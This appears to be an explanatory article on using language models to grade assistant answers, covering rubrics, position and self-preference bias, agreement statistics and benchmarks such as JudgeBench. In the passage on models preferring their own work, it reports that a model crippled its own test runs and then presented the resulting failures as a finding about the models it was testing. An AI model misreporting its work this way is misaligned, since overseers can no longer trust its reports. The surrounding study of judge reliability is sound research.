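# Language models as judges of assistant answers: unsupported verdicts and misread requests

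## How a language model grades an assistant's answer

An LLM judge is a large language model that grades text, usually from another model. Someone sends it a user's request and one or more answers from an AI assistant, and asks which answer is better or how good a single answer is. The judge returns a verdict, which may be a preferred answer, a score, or a pass or fail. In most set-ups it also writes a rationale that explains the verdict.

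Open-ended answers are hard to grade cheaply without a language model. Older automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words and phrases that a text shares with a reference text. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this fails where a request has many valid answers. Sentences with the same words can also differ in meaning. "Venus is nearer the Sun than Mercury" uses the same words as "Mercury is nearer the Sun than Venus", but only the second is true. Human graders can tell them apart, but *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes expert grading as costly, hard to scale and prone to inconsistency. A language model costs much less per answer and needs only a new prompt for a new grading task.

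### What people do with the verdicts

The most visible use of a judge's verdicts is ranking models. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user prompts, a judge compares each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model, and the benchmark combines the verdicts into one score per model. Developers also use verdicts to train models. A judge grades the answers a model produces during training, a program converts the verdicts into a numerical reward, and reinforcement learning shifts the model towards answers that receive higher rewards.

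Companies also use model judges to evaluate live products. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) surveyed teams with deployed AI agents. Of the 31 respondents who described their evaluation methods, 52% used a model as judge and 74% used human review. In the paper's case studies, every team that used a judge also kept people involved, for instance by sending low-confidence cases to experts.

A wrong verdict does more harm in some of these uses than in others. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 judge the same 500 pairs of Arena-Hard answers three times, with identical instructions and the sampling temperature at zero. The overall score moved by about one point between runs, but the verdict changed between win, tie and loss on 21.2% of the prompts. That rate is probably higher than usual, because Yorke picked two models of nearly equal strength and close calls were common.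 The changes went in both directions and mostly cancelled out, so they would have little effect on a ranking. But a single verdict gets no such averaging when it becomes a training label or decides whether an expert ever looks at a customer's conversation.

### One call, step by step

Take an invented example. A user asks an assistant to explain to a child, in at most 60 words, why Venus is hotter than Mercury. Answer A has 48 words:

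> Venus has a very thick blanket of air. Sunlight gets in, but the heat can't get back out, so Venus stays hotter than an oven all day and all night. Mercury is closer to the Sun, but it has almost no air, so its heat escapes into space.

Answer B is polished, friendly and 90 words long, but the explanation it gives the child, that Venus is hotter because it is nearer the Sun, is false. The judge writes "B is clearer and more detailed" and picks B.

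**The prompt.** A judge usually has only the prompt and what it learned in training to go on. The prompt contains instructions, the user's request, the answer or answers between markers, and the form the verdict should take. Under the Arena-Hard prompt, which Yorke reprints in full, the judge must first write its own answer to the request, then compare both assistants' answers with it and correct any mistakes. It must also weigh how helpful, relevant and concise each answer is, consider creativity where that matters, and look for important missing information. It then chooses one of five labels, which run from "A significantly better" through a tie to "B significantly better". A judge that followed these instructions for the Venus request would have had its own explanation, presumably one about the atmosphere, to compare with B's claim about distance.

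In pairwise grading, which Arena-Hard uses, the judge sees two answers and chooses the better one. In single-answer grading, it sees one answer and scores it. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) prints a single-answer prompt that asks for an integer from 0 to 9 and no other output. Gu and colleagues report that models agree with people better on pairs than on scores. But an answer with a false claim in it can win a pairwise comparison if the other answer is worse. The verdict can also depend on which answer comes first, so careful users run each pair in both orders and combine the results.

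The two formats can disagree. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct grade answers both ways and found a contradiction in 23.32% of pairs. Either the lower-scored answer won or tied the direct comparison, or two answers with equal scores did not tie. They attribute much of this to the five-point scale, on which answers of visibly different quality can both receive a 4.

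**The rubric.** A rubric is a written list of criteria against which the judge grades. It may be as general as "helpful, relevant and concise", or someone may write it for one particular request. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, describe a common arrangement of the second sort for medical and scientific questions. The judge receives one criterion per call and returns a short explanation and a true or false. Each criterion has a weight, which may be negative, and a program computes the reward:

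reward = (sum of the weights of all criteria judged true) / (sum of the positive weights)

Suppose the Venus rubric gave 5 points for explaining that thick air traps heat, 3 for staying within 60 words, 2 for using words a child knows, and −4 for placing Venus nearer the Sun. Answer A earns 10/10, or 1. Answer B earns (2 − 4)/10, or −0.2, if its vocabulary is simple enough. A judge that misses both the false claim and the excess length gives B (3 + 2)/10, or 0.5. Training then reinforces an answer it should have discouraged.

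Putting all the criteria into one call saves money, but in experiments by Zhang and colleagues it made the judges less accurate in seven of eight settings. It also made the smaller of the two judges, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, more likely to mark criteria as met. Accuracy here means agreement with the majority vote of three stronger models.

**The reference answer.** Some prompts include an answer that whoever set up the judge takes to be correct. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends this for factual tasks, where the judge's own knowledge may be unreliable. It changes the task considerably, because the judge can compare the assistant's answer with the reference. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), Vaugrante and Hagendorff gave ten reasoning models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, 600 difficult exam questions, each with a model's answer and the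 verified one. The judges had only to decide whether the model's answer was correct, and they were right 96.5% of the time on average.

That figure needs care because, for 553 of the 600 items, the verdict treated as correct was the one on which at least 90% of the judge designs under test agreed. A mistake that nearly all of them shared would have counted as correct. Deciding whether a short answer matches a known one is also much easier than grading an explanation for a child.

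**The rationale and the verdict.** Each word a language model writes depends on the words before it, so a rationale can influence the verdict only if it comes first. Reasoning models complicate this because they work through the problem in a separate text before writing either. Designers disagree about which order is better. In *AutoSec-RAN* (2026), a project on the security of mobile networks, the judge Gemma-4-31B-IT writes four sub-scores before a short rationale so that the rationale cannot sway the scores.

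The evidence is mixed as well:

- *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that many judges became less consistent when they had to give the verdict without explaining it first, although a few of the strongest held steady or improved slightly on the harder material.
- Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that reasoning first added little once the criteria were clear.
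- Zhang and colleagues got the best-trained models in 12 of 16 settings from judges that gave the verdict first and the rationale second. They suspect that a weak judge can write a faulty critique and then follow it.

The last of these studies also found that rationales fitted their verdicts better when the model wrote the verdict first. This better fit may not reflect a real comparison, because a model that has already written "B" can produce reasons for B without having compared the answers.

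In Yorke's experiment, 41.6% of the prompts changed outcome when GPT-4.1 had to return only the label, without an explanation, and the share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%. The shorter prompt also dropped the instructions to write an answer first and to correct mistakes, so the missing explanation may not be the only cause. Yorke didn't have correct labels for most of the prompts, so it is unclear which version judged better.

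**Extracting the verdict.** A program has to turn the judge's text into data, usually by searching for a fixed label. Gu and colleagues note that this breaks easily, because a program that searches for "Response 1 is better" will miss "The better one is response 1." Designers can instead force the model's output into a fixed structure, which may lower its quality, or ignore the text and read the probabilities the model assigns to each possible score. Wang and colleagues used these probabilities to compute a weighted average score on a finer scale, which reduced their rate of contradictions from 23.32% to 14.89%.

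How a program handles unreadable outputs also matters. The program behind *AutoSec-RAN* retries up to three times and then excludes the item. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) ran debates between pairs of judges, and the software counted every unreadable first-round verdict as a vote for answer A. Some pairs seemed to gain around 30 percentage points in accuracy over the debate. Yang and colleagues did not attribute the gain to the debate because the software had kept no record of which outputs were unreadable.

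### What the judge usually lacks

The Arena-Hard prompt gives the judge the request and two answers, but no source to check them against. The judge writes its own answer from the same learned knowledge it uses to grade, so a judge that has wrongly learned that Venus is the innermost planet will repeat the mistake in its own answer and find that B agrees with it. Most set-ups also give the judge no tools, so it has to count internally or in its rationale, if it counts at all, whereas one line of code can count to 60 without error.

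A judge may also lack information that the user knew but did not write down, such as the child's age or whether the assistant has already explained what an atmosphere is. Luo and Gao (2026), who work on judges for customer-service agents at Meta, give a plainer example in *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents*. The sentence "we ship to that address in three days" can be true for one shop and a fabrication for another. Without information about the shop, a judge can assess only whether the sentence sounds plausible. Their remedy is to give all the judges the business's catalogue, policies and procedures from one shared data store.

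### Four ways the Venus verdict can fail

"B is clearer and more detailed" is an **unsupported verdict** because the judge cites nothing from the request, the answers or a source that would justify the choice. The same sentence would fit almost any pair of answers. By contrast, a reader can verify every part of "A explains the trapped heat in 48 words; B uses 90 and wrongly puts Venus nearer the Sun". An unsupported verdict may still be correct, as "A is clearer and more helpful" would be here.

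Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction when scoring rationales in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*. A rationale passes if it identifies the relevant error or the criterion of comparison, and fails if it only restates the verdict. They apply this test only to correct verdicts. It is somewhat more lenient than the definition above, because "clearer" counts as a criterion of comparison on a generous reading.

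B's claim about distance is an **unchecked fact**, a factual claim that the judge accepts without comparing it with anything. The judge chose the answer whose central claim is false, which a successful check would probably have prevented. The short rationale alone would not prove that the judge skipped the check, because a judge may check something and not mention it.

B exceeds the 60-word limit by 30 words and the judge does not detect this, so the limit is an **overlooked requirement**. A requirement, which many papers call a constraint, is something that the user, or a developer writing the system prompt that instructs the assistant, explicitly asks of the answer.

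An **invented requirement**, conversely, is a condition that nobody stated but that the judge penalises an answer for not meeting. Marking A down for giving no temperatures would be a clear case. The judge's phrase "more detailed" may reflect a milder one, since the user asked for brevity. But whether a requirement is invented also depends on the judge's prompt. The Arena-Hard prompt tells the judge to look for missing information that would be useful, so a judge that marks A down for lacking detail is arguably following its instructions. Under the 0-to-9 prompt in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, an answer should contain neither more nor less than the user asked for, so B's extra detail is a fault.

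### Error and bias

These labels describe what went wrong in the verdict, and Zhou and colleagues distinguish two reasons why. Every answer has qualities that bear on the task, such as being true and keeping to the word limit, and features that do not, such as a confident tone. An ideal verdict depends only on the relevant qualities. A judge makes a **judgment error** when it misjudges those qualities because it lacks the knowledge or reasons badly. It shows **judgment bias** when it is swayed by the irrelevant features, or by irrelevant surroundings such as the order of the answers. Formally, a judge is biased if its verdicts shift systematically when the irrelevant features change and the relevant qualities stay fixed.

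As an example of an error, Zhou and colleagues describe a judge that prefers an answer giving the square root of 36 as 7. They think earlier work, which classified such cases as bias, confused a lack of ability with a skewed preference.

The Venus verdict could reflect bias or error, and the rationale doesn't show which. Testing this would require running the judge again with B's content and length unchanged but its polish removed. If the judge then prefers A, the polish caused the original verdict. If it still prefers B, error is the more likely explanation, though some other bias could produce the same result. Length normally shouldn't matter, and a judge that favors long answers for their own sake is biased. In this request, however, length is part of the task, so a judge that simply misses the 90 words has made an error.

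### Measuring agreement: Cohen's kappa

The usual way to find out whether a judge can be trusted is to compare its verdicts with those of people, although few studies do so. Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite an analysis of papers on text generation in which fewer than 8% of the studies that used a judge explicitly validated it against human judgment. Where researchers do compare, the share of matching verdicts can flatter the judge, because two graders who pass nearly everything will agree often without looking closely at anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

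kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

*AdversaBench* (2026) explains chance agreement as how often two graders would agree if each voted independently at their own usual rate. Suppose a person and a judge each pass 80% of answers. By chance, both would pass an answer 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time and both would fail it 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time, so they would agree 68% of the time. If they actually agree on 80% of answers, kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. Out of 100 answers, they both pass 70, both fail 10 and disagree on 20. The judge therefore fails only 10 of the 20 answers that the person fails.

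A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. *AdversaBench* notes that values above 0.8 are usually read as strong and values from 0.6 to 0.8 as moderate. If two graders agree on 80% of answers, kappa is 0.6 when both pass half the answers and about −0.11 when both pass 90%. In practice, kappa is often well below raw agreement. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) cites a study with 80% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.59. On MT-Bench, a widely used set of test conversations, *Reliability without Validity* (2026) equates 85% agreement with a kappa of about 0.48.

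Kappa can be very low when nearly all answers deserve the same verdict, even if the graders agree on the hard cases. *Judging the Judges* (2024) objects that kappa computes chance agreement from each grader's own pass rate, and so adjusts for differences in leniency that a comparison should reveal. Kappa also measures agreement rather than truth, so a person and a judge who both miss the false claim about Venus and prefer B count as agreeing.

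## Comparing judges with human graders

Much of the trust in model judges comes from a 2023 comparison with human graders, when GPT-4 was the strongest public model. For *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions with ten in each of eight categories, such as writing, maths and coding. The second turn often adds a requirement. For example, one question asks for a travel post about Hawaii, then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A.

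Six models answered the questions, from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B, which had no training as an assistant. Fifty-eight people, most of them graduate students, compared pairs of answers and cast about 3,000 votes. GPT-4 compared the pairs too, each in both orders, and if the winner changed with the order, the researchers recorded a tie. They then calculated how often two graders picked at random would give the same verdict on a random question:

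| | GPT-4 and a person | Two people | Random verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties left out | 85% | 81% | 50% |
| Ties counted | 66% | 63% | 33% |

GPT-4 agreed with people slightly more often than people agreed with one another, but that doesn't make it a better grader than they were. Suppose each person sides with the majority on 90% of questions, independently of everyone else. Two people will then agree 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time, while a judge that always sides with the majority will agree with a random person 90% of the time. Zheng and colleagues interpreted their result similarly, as a sign that GPT-4's verdicts were close to majority opinion.

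The comparison made the method standard because there seems to be little reason to pay a second human grader if GPT-4 agrees with the first at least as often as the second would. The team also released the questions, the votes and 30,000 conversations, so anyone could repeat the comparison with a new judge.

The same paper contains several reasons for caution. Leaving out ties removed 36% of the comparisons between GPT-4 and people, presumably the closest ones. Agreement on the rest ranged from 70% for models of similar strength to nearly 100% for very unequal ones, and a developer choosing between two versions of a product can usually expect agreement near 70%. GPT-4 was also poor at grading maths. On ten questions, with the assistants' answers shown in both orders, it accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. This fell to 6 when it had to solve the problem before grading, and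 to 3 when the prompt included a solution it had written without seeing the assistants' answers. GPT-4 could solve one elementary problem on its own but got it wrong after reading the answers it was grading.

### Taking out chance and putting back ties

In March and April 2026, the team behind *Reliability without Validity* repeated the comparison with 21 judges and about 541,000 judgments. They used three benchmarks. MT-Bench supplied 2,391 pairs with human votes. RewardBench supplied 2,981 pairs in which one answer counts as better. JudgeBench supplied 350 items whose labels record which answer is correct, whichever one people might like more. Five of the judges show the pattern:

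| Judge | MT-Bench agreement | MT-Bench kappa | RewardBench kappa | JudgeBench kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 0.489 | 0.879 | 0.875 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 0.465 | 0.769 | 0.283 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 0.457 | 0.879 | 0.606 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 0.451 | 0.745 | 0.309 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 80.3% | 0.392 | 0.679 | 0.271 |

On MT-Bench, every judge's kappa was between 34 and 41 percentage points below its raw agreement. The paper attributes this to chance, but chance can't explain all of it. With three equally common verdicts (A, B and tie), random graders would agree a third of the time, and 85% agreement would give a kappa of (0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or about 0.78. A kappa of 0.48 corresponds to agreement of about 65%, almost exactly the level Zheng and colleagues found when they counted ties. The paper's percentages probably leave out ties while its kappas include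 them, which would explain much of the drop.

Chance agreement is easier to estimate on RewardBench, because its labels have no ties and random graders would agree half the time. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with 94.3% of the labels, which should give a kappa of 0.886, and the paper reports 0.879. Correcting for chance agreement therefore changes little for a strong judge on clear-cut pairs.

The larger problem with MT-Bench is that it barely separates good judges from bad ones. All 21 kappas lie between 0.376 and 0.511. GPT-4o, from May 2024, scored 0.451 and GPT-5.4, from March 2026, scored 0.457, whereas on JudgeBench the newer model's kappa was nearly twice the older one's. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, so a team that chose its judge by agreement with human votes would have preferred it to GPT-5.4. Noisy votes are probably part of the explanation. If two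 people agree on only 63% of comparisons, even an excellent judge can't match individual votes much more often than a mediocre one. The benchmarks also measure different things, since a judge can share people's taste in answers without being able to tell which is right.

These scores come from one prompt, and the team switched off or limited built-in reasoning for most of the reasoning models. GPT-5.4 and several others might score higher with it on.

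How well a judge compares with people can also depend on the task. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) compared 54 judges with human graders who were scoring answers against a reference answer. Three people graded each of 1,994 items, and the average kappa between them was 0.801. Of the 54 judges, 27 reached or exceeded the human range. Mixtral 8x22B was one of the four that exceeded it, with a kappa of 0.813, yet it came last of 21 on JudgeBench. Grading at a human level with a reference answer therefore doesn't show that a judge can do so without one.

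### Consistent judges that discriminate poorly

Some teams validate a judge by running it several times and checking that its verdicts match. *Reliability without Validity* also measured this consistency, on a scale where 1 means identical verdicts in every run. Qwen 3 8B had the highest score of any judge on MT-Bench, 0.992, but also the strongest position bias. When pairs are shown in both orders, an unbiased judge picks each position half the time, but Qwen 3 8B picked one position about 69% of the time. On JudgeBench, swapping the two answers changed its verdict on 37% of items, and its kappa was 0.289. Gemini 2.5 Flash was also consistent on repeated runs, at 0.988, and had a milder position bias, with a split of roughly 62 to 38.

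A program that always printed "A" would be perfectly consistent but useless as a judge. The team used a sampling temperature of zero throughout, which leaves little room for a model's verdicts to vary, so high consistency is weak evidence of any other quality. The best judges were both consistent and balanced between positions. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.958 for consistency on MT-Bench and picked each position almost exactly half the time.

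An agreement figure can also leave out the effects of position bias. Zheng and colleagues counted a verdict as a tie if it changed with the order of the answers, and their 85% excludes ties. This is a sensible way to keep position bias out of a ranking, but it means that the 85% covers only comparisons on which GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders. When they tested it on pairs of very similar answers, it did so for just 65% of them.

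Statistics from educational testing have a related weakness. One of them, KR-20, estimates how reliably a set of pass-or-fail exam questions measures students, and some teams compute it from a judge's pass-or-fail verdicts on a rubric. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes a case in which KR-20 was 0.52, the same value a scorer that never made a mistake would have received. The number mostly reflected which answers were in the set. With one judge and one prompt, the data contain no variation between graders, so they can't show how much of the result is due to the judge.

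### When a judge may replace a person

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) proposes a stricter standard than high agreement. A judge may replace human graders if it represents the group about as well as the group's own members do. The test needs at least three people who have all graded the same modest sample of answers, and it works like this:

1. Set one person aside, say Ana, and treat the others as the comparison group.
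2. For each answer, count how many of the others gave the same verdict as Ana and how many gave the same verdict as the judge.
3. Give the judge a point if it matched at least as many of them as Ana did. Give Ana a point if she matched at least as many as the judge did. If they matched equally many, both get a point.
4. Divide each total by the number of answers. Then subtract a margin from Ana's rate, because the judge is cheaper and a small loss of quality may be worth it. The suggested margin is 0.2 if the people are experts and 0.1 if they are crowd workers, with 0.15 for skilled graders in between.
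5. Use a paired significance test to check whether the judge's rate is really above Ana's reduced rate. If it is, the judge wins against Ana.
6. Repeat this for every person, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose the judge earns 88 points on 100 answers and Ana, a skilled grader, earns 92. With a margin of 0.15, the judge wins if its score of 0.88 is significantly above 0.77 (0.92 minus 0.15). With this many answers it is, though the judge would lose without the margin.

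The test is stricter than a bare percentage because the judge has to do well against individual people, and a good result on a handful of answers isn't enough. In experiments with six models on ten datasets, the models passed only some of the time, and closed models such as GPT-4o did better than open ones. *AltRA-Test* (2026) extends the idea to the common case where different people grade different answers. It repeatedly draws small panels of human verdicts, replaces one verdict in each with the judge's, and checks whether agreement within the panels falls. About 100 items are often enough. The models passed in roughly half of the setups with real data, and the result depended mainly on the task.

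Because of the margin, a judge that does badly on hard answers can still pass if most of the answers are easy. Imagine that 90 of 100 answers are so clear that everyone agrees on them, including the judge, and that the judge does worse than Ana on all of the other ten. Ana's rate is 1.00 and the judge's is 0.90. If the graders are experts, the judge has to beat only 0.80, which it does easily. But those ten hard answers may be the reason for hiring experts. A team that cares about them should run the test on a sample with many hard answers, or choose a smaller margin.

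Comparisons between judges and human graders also depend on how the human verdicts are combined. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* cites a judge that agreed with at least one expert on 83% of items but with the majority of experts on only 51%. The more experts there are, and the more they disagree, the easier it is to match at least one of them.

### How judge errors distort a score

Teams often report a judge's verdicts as a pass rate, such as "69% of answers were acceptable". This rate is accurate if the judge wrongly accepts as many answers as it wrongly rejects, but some evidence suggests that judges wrongly accept more often. *Judging the Judges* found in 2024 that models, especially small ones, tended to accept an answer when in doubt, and that they caught completely wrong answers more reliably than partly wrong ones.

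*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) suggests that the same is true of newer models. It compared four judges with clinicians on whether each of 50 answers expressed appropriate uncertainty. All four judges were more lenient than the stricter clinician. GPT-5.5 alone accepted 17 answers that this clinician rejected. Requiring all four judges to accept an answer roughly halved that number, but so did using Grok alone. These comparisons are rough because they rest on only 50 answers.

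The size of the distortion follows from two rates. Let s be the share of good answers that the judge accepts and t the share of bad answers that it rejects. If the true pass rate is p, the judge accepts a fraction s of the good answers and a fraction 1 − t of the bad ones:

observed rate = s × p + (1 − t) × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives

true rate = (observed rate + t − 1) / (s + t − 1)

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Suppose s is 0.95, t is 0.70 and 60% of the answers are actually good. The judge's verdicts put the share of good answers at 0.95 × 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.69, which is nine percentage points too high. Yet the verdicts are right on 85% of the answers, which many teams would accept without further questions. Putting 0.69 into the formula gives the true share, 0.60.

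The divisor, s + t − 1, is 0.65 here. The judge shrinks differences between systems by the same factor, so a true gap of ten points appears as 6.5. If the divisor is zero, the judge accepts good and bad answers equally often, and no correction is possible.

Estimates of s and t come from answers that people have graded, and they are uncertain. If the estimate of 0.70 for t comes from only 50 bad answers, the usual 95% interval runs from about 0.57 to 0.83. An observed rate of 0.69 is then compatible with a true rate from 0.50 to 0.67, even if s is known exactly. Most validation sets contain fewer bad answers than good ones, so t is usually less certain than s.

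A harder problem is that s and t depend on the answers being judged as well as on the judge. A second system might have the same true quality, 60% good, but slightly more polished bad answers, so that the judge accepts 40% of them instead of 30%. Its score would be 0.95 × 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.73, four points higher than the first system's. Correcting with the old rates would increase the error, because it would turn 0.73 into 0.66 and make the second system appear six points better instead of four.

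This could easily happen when a developer trains a model on the judge's own verdicts. Training rewards every answer the judge accepts, including bad ones, so the bad answers that remain will tend to be the kind the judge misses. The correction is safe only if people grade a fresh sample from each system being compared, which reduces the savings from using a judge.

### Choosing among answers to the same prompt

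An overall agreement figure mixes two abilities: recognising which prompts tend to get good answers, and recognising which answer to a given prompt is best. If answers about Venus are mostly good and answers about a difficult point of tax law are mostly bad, a judge that gives every Venus answer 9 out of 10 and every tax answer 3 will produce scores that correlate well with human ones. But those scores can't be used to choose the best answer to either question.

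Products use judges for this second task in an arrangement called best-of-n, where a model writes several answers to the same prompt, the judge scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score answers to 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between anonymous models. Each prompt had four serious answers, all from Llama models, and each answer came with a stored reference score. GPT-5's scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 across all the answers, but at 0.27 among answers to the same prompt.

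To see what this meant for users, Landesberg calculated how much of the possible improvement the judge captured:

recovery = (judge's pick − random pick) / (best answer − random pick)

where each term is an average reference score. The result was 21%. The judge picked the best of the four answers 31.6% of the time, when a random choice would manage about 25%.

Most of the overall correlation came from differences between prompts, which accounted for 81% of the variation in the reference scores and 74% of the variation in GPT-5's. These differences don't help in choosing among answers to the same prompt. GPT-5 also used only about 20 different values on its scale from 0 to 100. It gave identical scores in two thirds of the comparisons between answers to the same prompt, and the program then chose between them at random.

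GPT-5 did much better when it compared two answers directly than when it scored them separately. On 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 60% to 4% and recovery rose from 21% to 61%. Among pairs that had tied even though the reference scores differed, the direct comparison was right 78.5% of the time, so the model could tell apart many answers it had scored equally. The 7,000 pairs included 500 easy ones with a deliberately bad answer, which raise the recovery figures. Choosing between two answers is also easier than choosing among four.

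The candidates in this experiment were also close in quality, since two of the four came from the same model with the same instructions. Choosing between answers from very different models would be easier. And because Landesberg used the stored reference scores instead of collecting new human votes, the exact percentages depend on how good those scores are. The main point doesn't depend on the exact percentages, because any quality that raises or lowers all the answers to a prompt together adds to overall agreement but doesn't help the judge choose between them. A team that uses a judge for best-of-n should therefore measure agreement separately within each prompt.

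### Models that prefer their own work

In MT-Bench, people and model judges compared one model's answer with another's. A judge might also have to compare its own work with a person's, for example when a company uses a model both to do a task and to decide whether the result is good enough.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including two of the strongest of late 2026, on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a group that researches trends in AI. None met Epoch's standard for its employees, so a model left to approve its own results would often have had to reject them.

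If a model approved such work anyway, the cause might be a bias towards a familiar style or an ordinary error. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment from an earlier round of the same project, in which GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A model that misses such a flaw while doing the work may also miss it while grading. Giving the judge another model's report with the same flaw could separate the two explanations. The judge has a bias if it marks that report down for the flaw but lets its own pass.

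Zheng and colleagues (2023) thought they had too little data to decide whether judges favour their own answers. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a rate 25% higher, but GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which greater capability did not reduce self-preference and could make it worse.

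A validation set of only model answers can't show whether a judge underrates good human answers. If the judge will later compare human answers with the model's, the set has to include some written by people.

### What a matching verdict leaves open

All of these methods treat human verdicts as the standard, but human graders also make mistakes. When the judge and the grader both miss an error, as with the false claim about Venus, it counts as agreement, and when only the judge catches one, it counts against the judge. More careful graders would reduce both problems, but they cost more.

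When a grader disagreed with GPT-4, Zheng and colleagues showed the grader GPT-4's verdict and asked whether it was reasonable. Graders said yes in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. GPT-4's verdict was probably based on a valid point in some of these cases, but in others graders may have abandoned a correct choice because the rationale was fluent. The data don't distinguish between these two kinds of cases.

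A judge can also match a human grader's verdict without checking the answers. When there are only two possible verdicts, a random guess matches half the time. Suppose a judge knows the right verdict in 70% of comparisons and guesses at random in the other 30%. It will agree with a perfect grader 85% of the time, and 15 of every 85 matching verdicts will be guesses. A judge that relies on polish or a confident tone can do better than random guessing if the good answers in the test set are usually the polished ones. It will agree less often when it is used on answers that are polished but wrong.

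The example that opens Zheng and colleagues' paper illustrates the problem, apparently by accident. A user asks how it affects daily life when the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, buys bonds. LLaMA-13B's answer merely repeats phrases about the money supply. Vicuna-13B's answer gives three examples, but the first, that interest rates on mortgages and car loans may go up, is backwards. Buying bonds raises their price and lowers their yield, which tends to make borrowing cheaper. GPT-4 called Vicuna-13B's answer "relevant and accurate" and preferred it. Almost any human grader would have preferred it too, since LLaMA-13B's barely addresses the question, so the verdict would count as a success in every comparison described above.

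## Tests with a known correct answer: does the judge check facts?

Some researchers test judges on questions with an objective answer, such as exam problems or programming tasks with automatic tests, so that they don't have to rely on human graders, who can make mistakes. The correct verdict is known in advance, so a judge that prefers a fluent wrong answer is marked wrong, even if most people would have preferred that answer too.

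These tests are limited mostly to questions with a checkable answer, because no answer key exists for a good explanation of Venus to a child. Many of the questions are also harder than what users usually ask, so a judge that fails on them might still notice a simpler error, such as a false claim about the order of the planets.

### How JudgeBench builds its pairs

*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the principle that a judge should first check whether an answer does what the user asked, then whether it is factually and logically correct, and only then whether people would like its style. For example, if a user asks for the capital of Spain, the judge should prefer the wrong answer "Barcelona" to "1+1=2", which is true but ignores the question. If two answers both address the question, the correct one should win even if the other is better written.

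The benchmark concentrates on correctness. Tan and colleagues built each pair as follows:

1. They took a hard question with a known answer. Knowledge questions came from college-level exams, reasoning and maths problems from puzzles and competitions, and coding problems from programming contests.
2. GPT-4o answered the question several times, and a program checked each answer against the key.
3. They discarded the question if all the answers were right or all were wrong.
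4. GPT-4o-mini also graded the answers, and they dropped any on which it disagreed with the program. This removed answers that had failed only because of their formatting, which a judge could have spotted without checking the content.
5. They paired a correct answer with an incorrect one.

This gave 350 pairs of answers: 154 on knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on maths and 42 on coding. One model wrote both answers in each pair, so they are similar in style and the judge can tell them apart mainly by content.

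One pair of answers concerns a noisy communication channel. The output power is 2, including noise power of 1, and the question asks how many bits the channel can carry. This capacity is half the base-2 logarithm of 1 plus the ratio of signal power to noise power. The signal power is 2 − 1 = 1, so the capacity is 0.5 bits. The wrong answer uses the same formula but treats the whole output power as signal, which gives 0.7925 bits. Both answers look like competent textbook solutions, so a judge has to work through the problem to tell which is correct.

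The judge sees each pair in both orders. It earns the point if it prefers the correct answer both times, or once with a tie the other time. Contradictory verdicts and double ties count as wrong. Tan and colleagues compare the scores with a guessing baseline of 50%, but this is too high for many judges. A judge that flipped a coin each time would choose the correct answer twice on only 25% of pairs, and one that always picked the first answer would score zero. A judge that scores 50% may therefore have some ability along with a strong position bias.

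These are some of the scores with the Arena-Hard prompt, in percent:

| Judge | Knowledge | Reasoning | Maths | Coding | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.7 | 54.1 | 75.0 | 59.5 | 56.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.3 | 66.3 | 66.1 | 64.3 | 64.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.1 | 82.7 | 80.4 | 92.9 | 73.1 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 63.0 | 69.4 | 83.9 | 83.3 | 70.6 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 67.5 | 89.8 | 87.5 | 100.0 | 80.9 |

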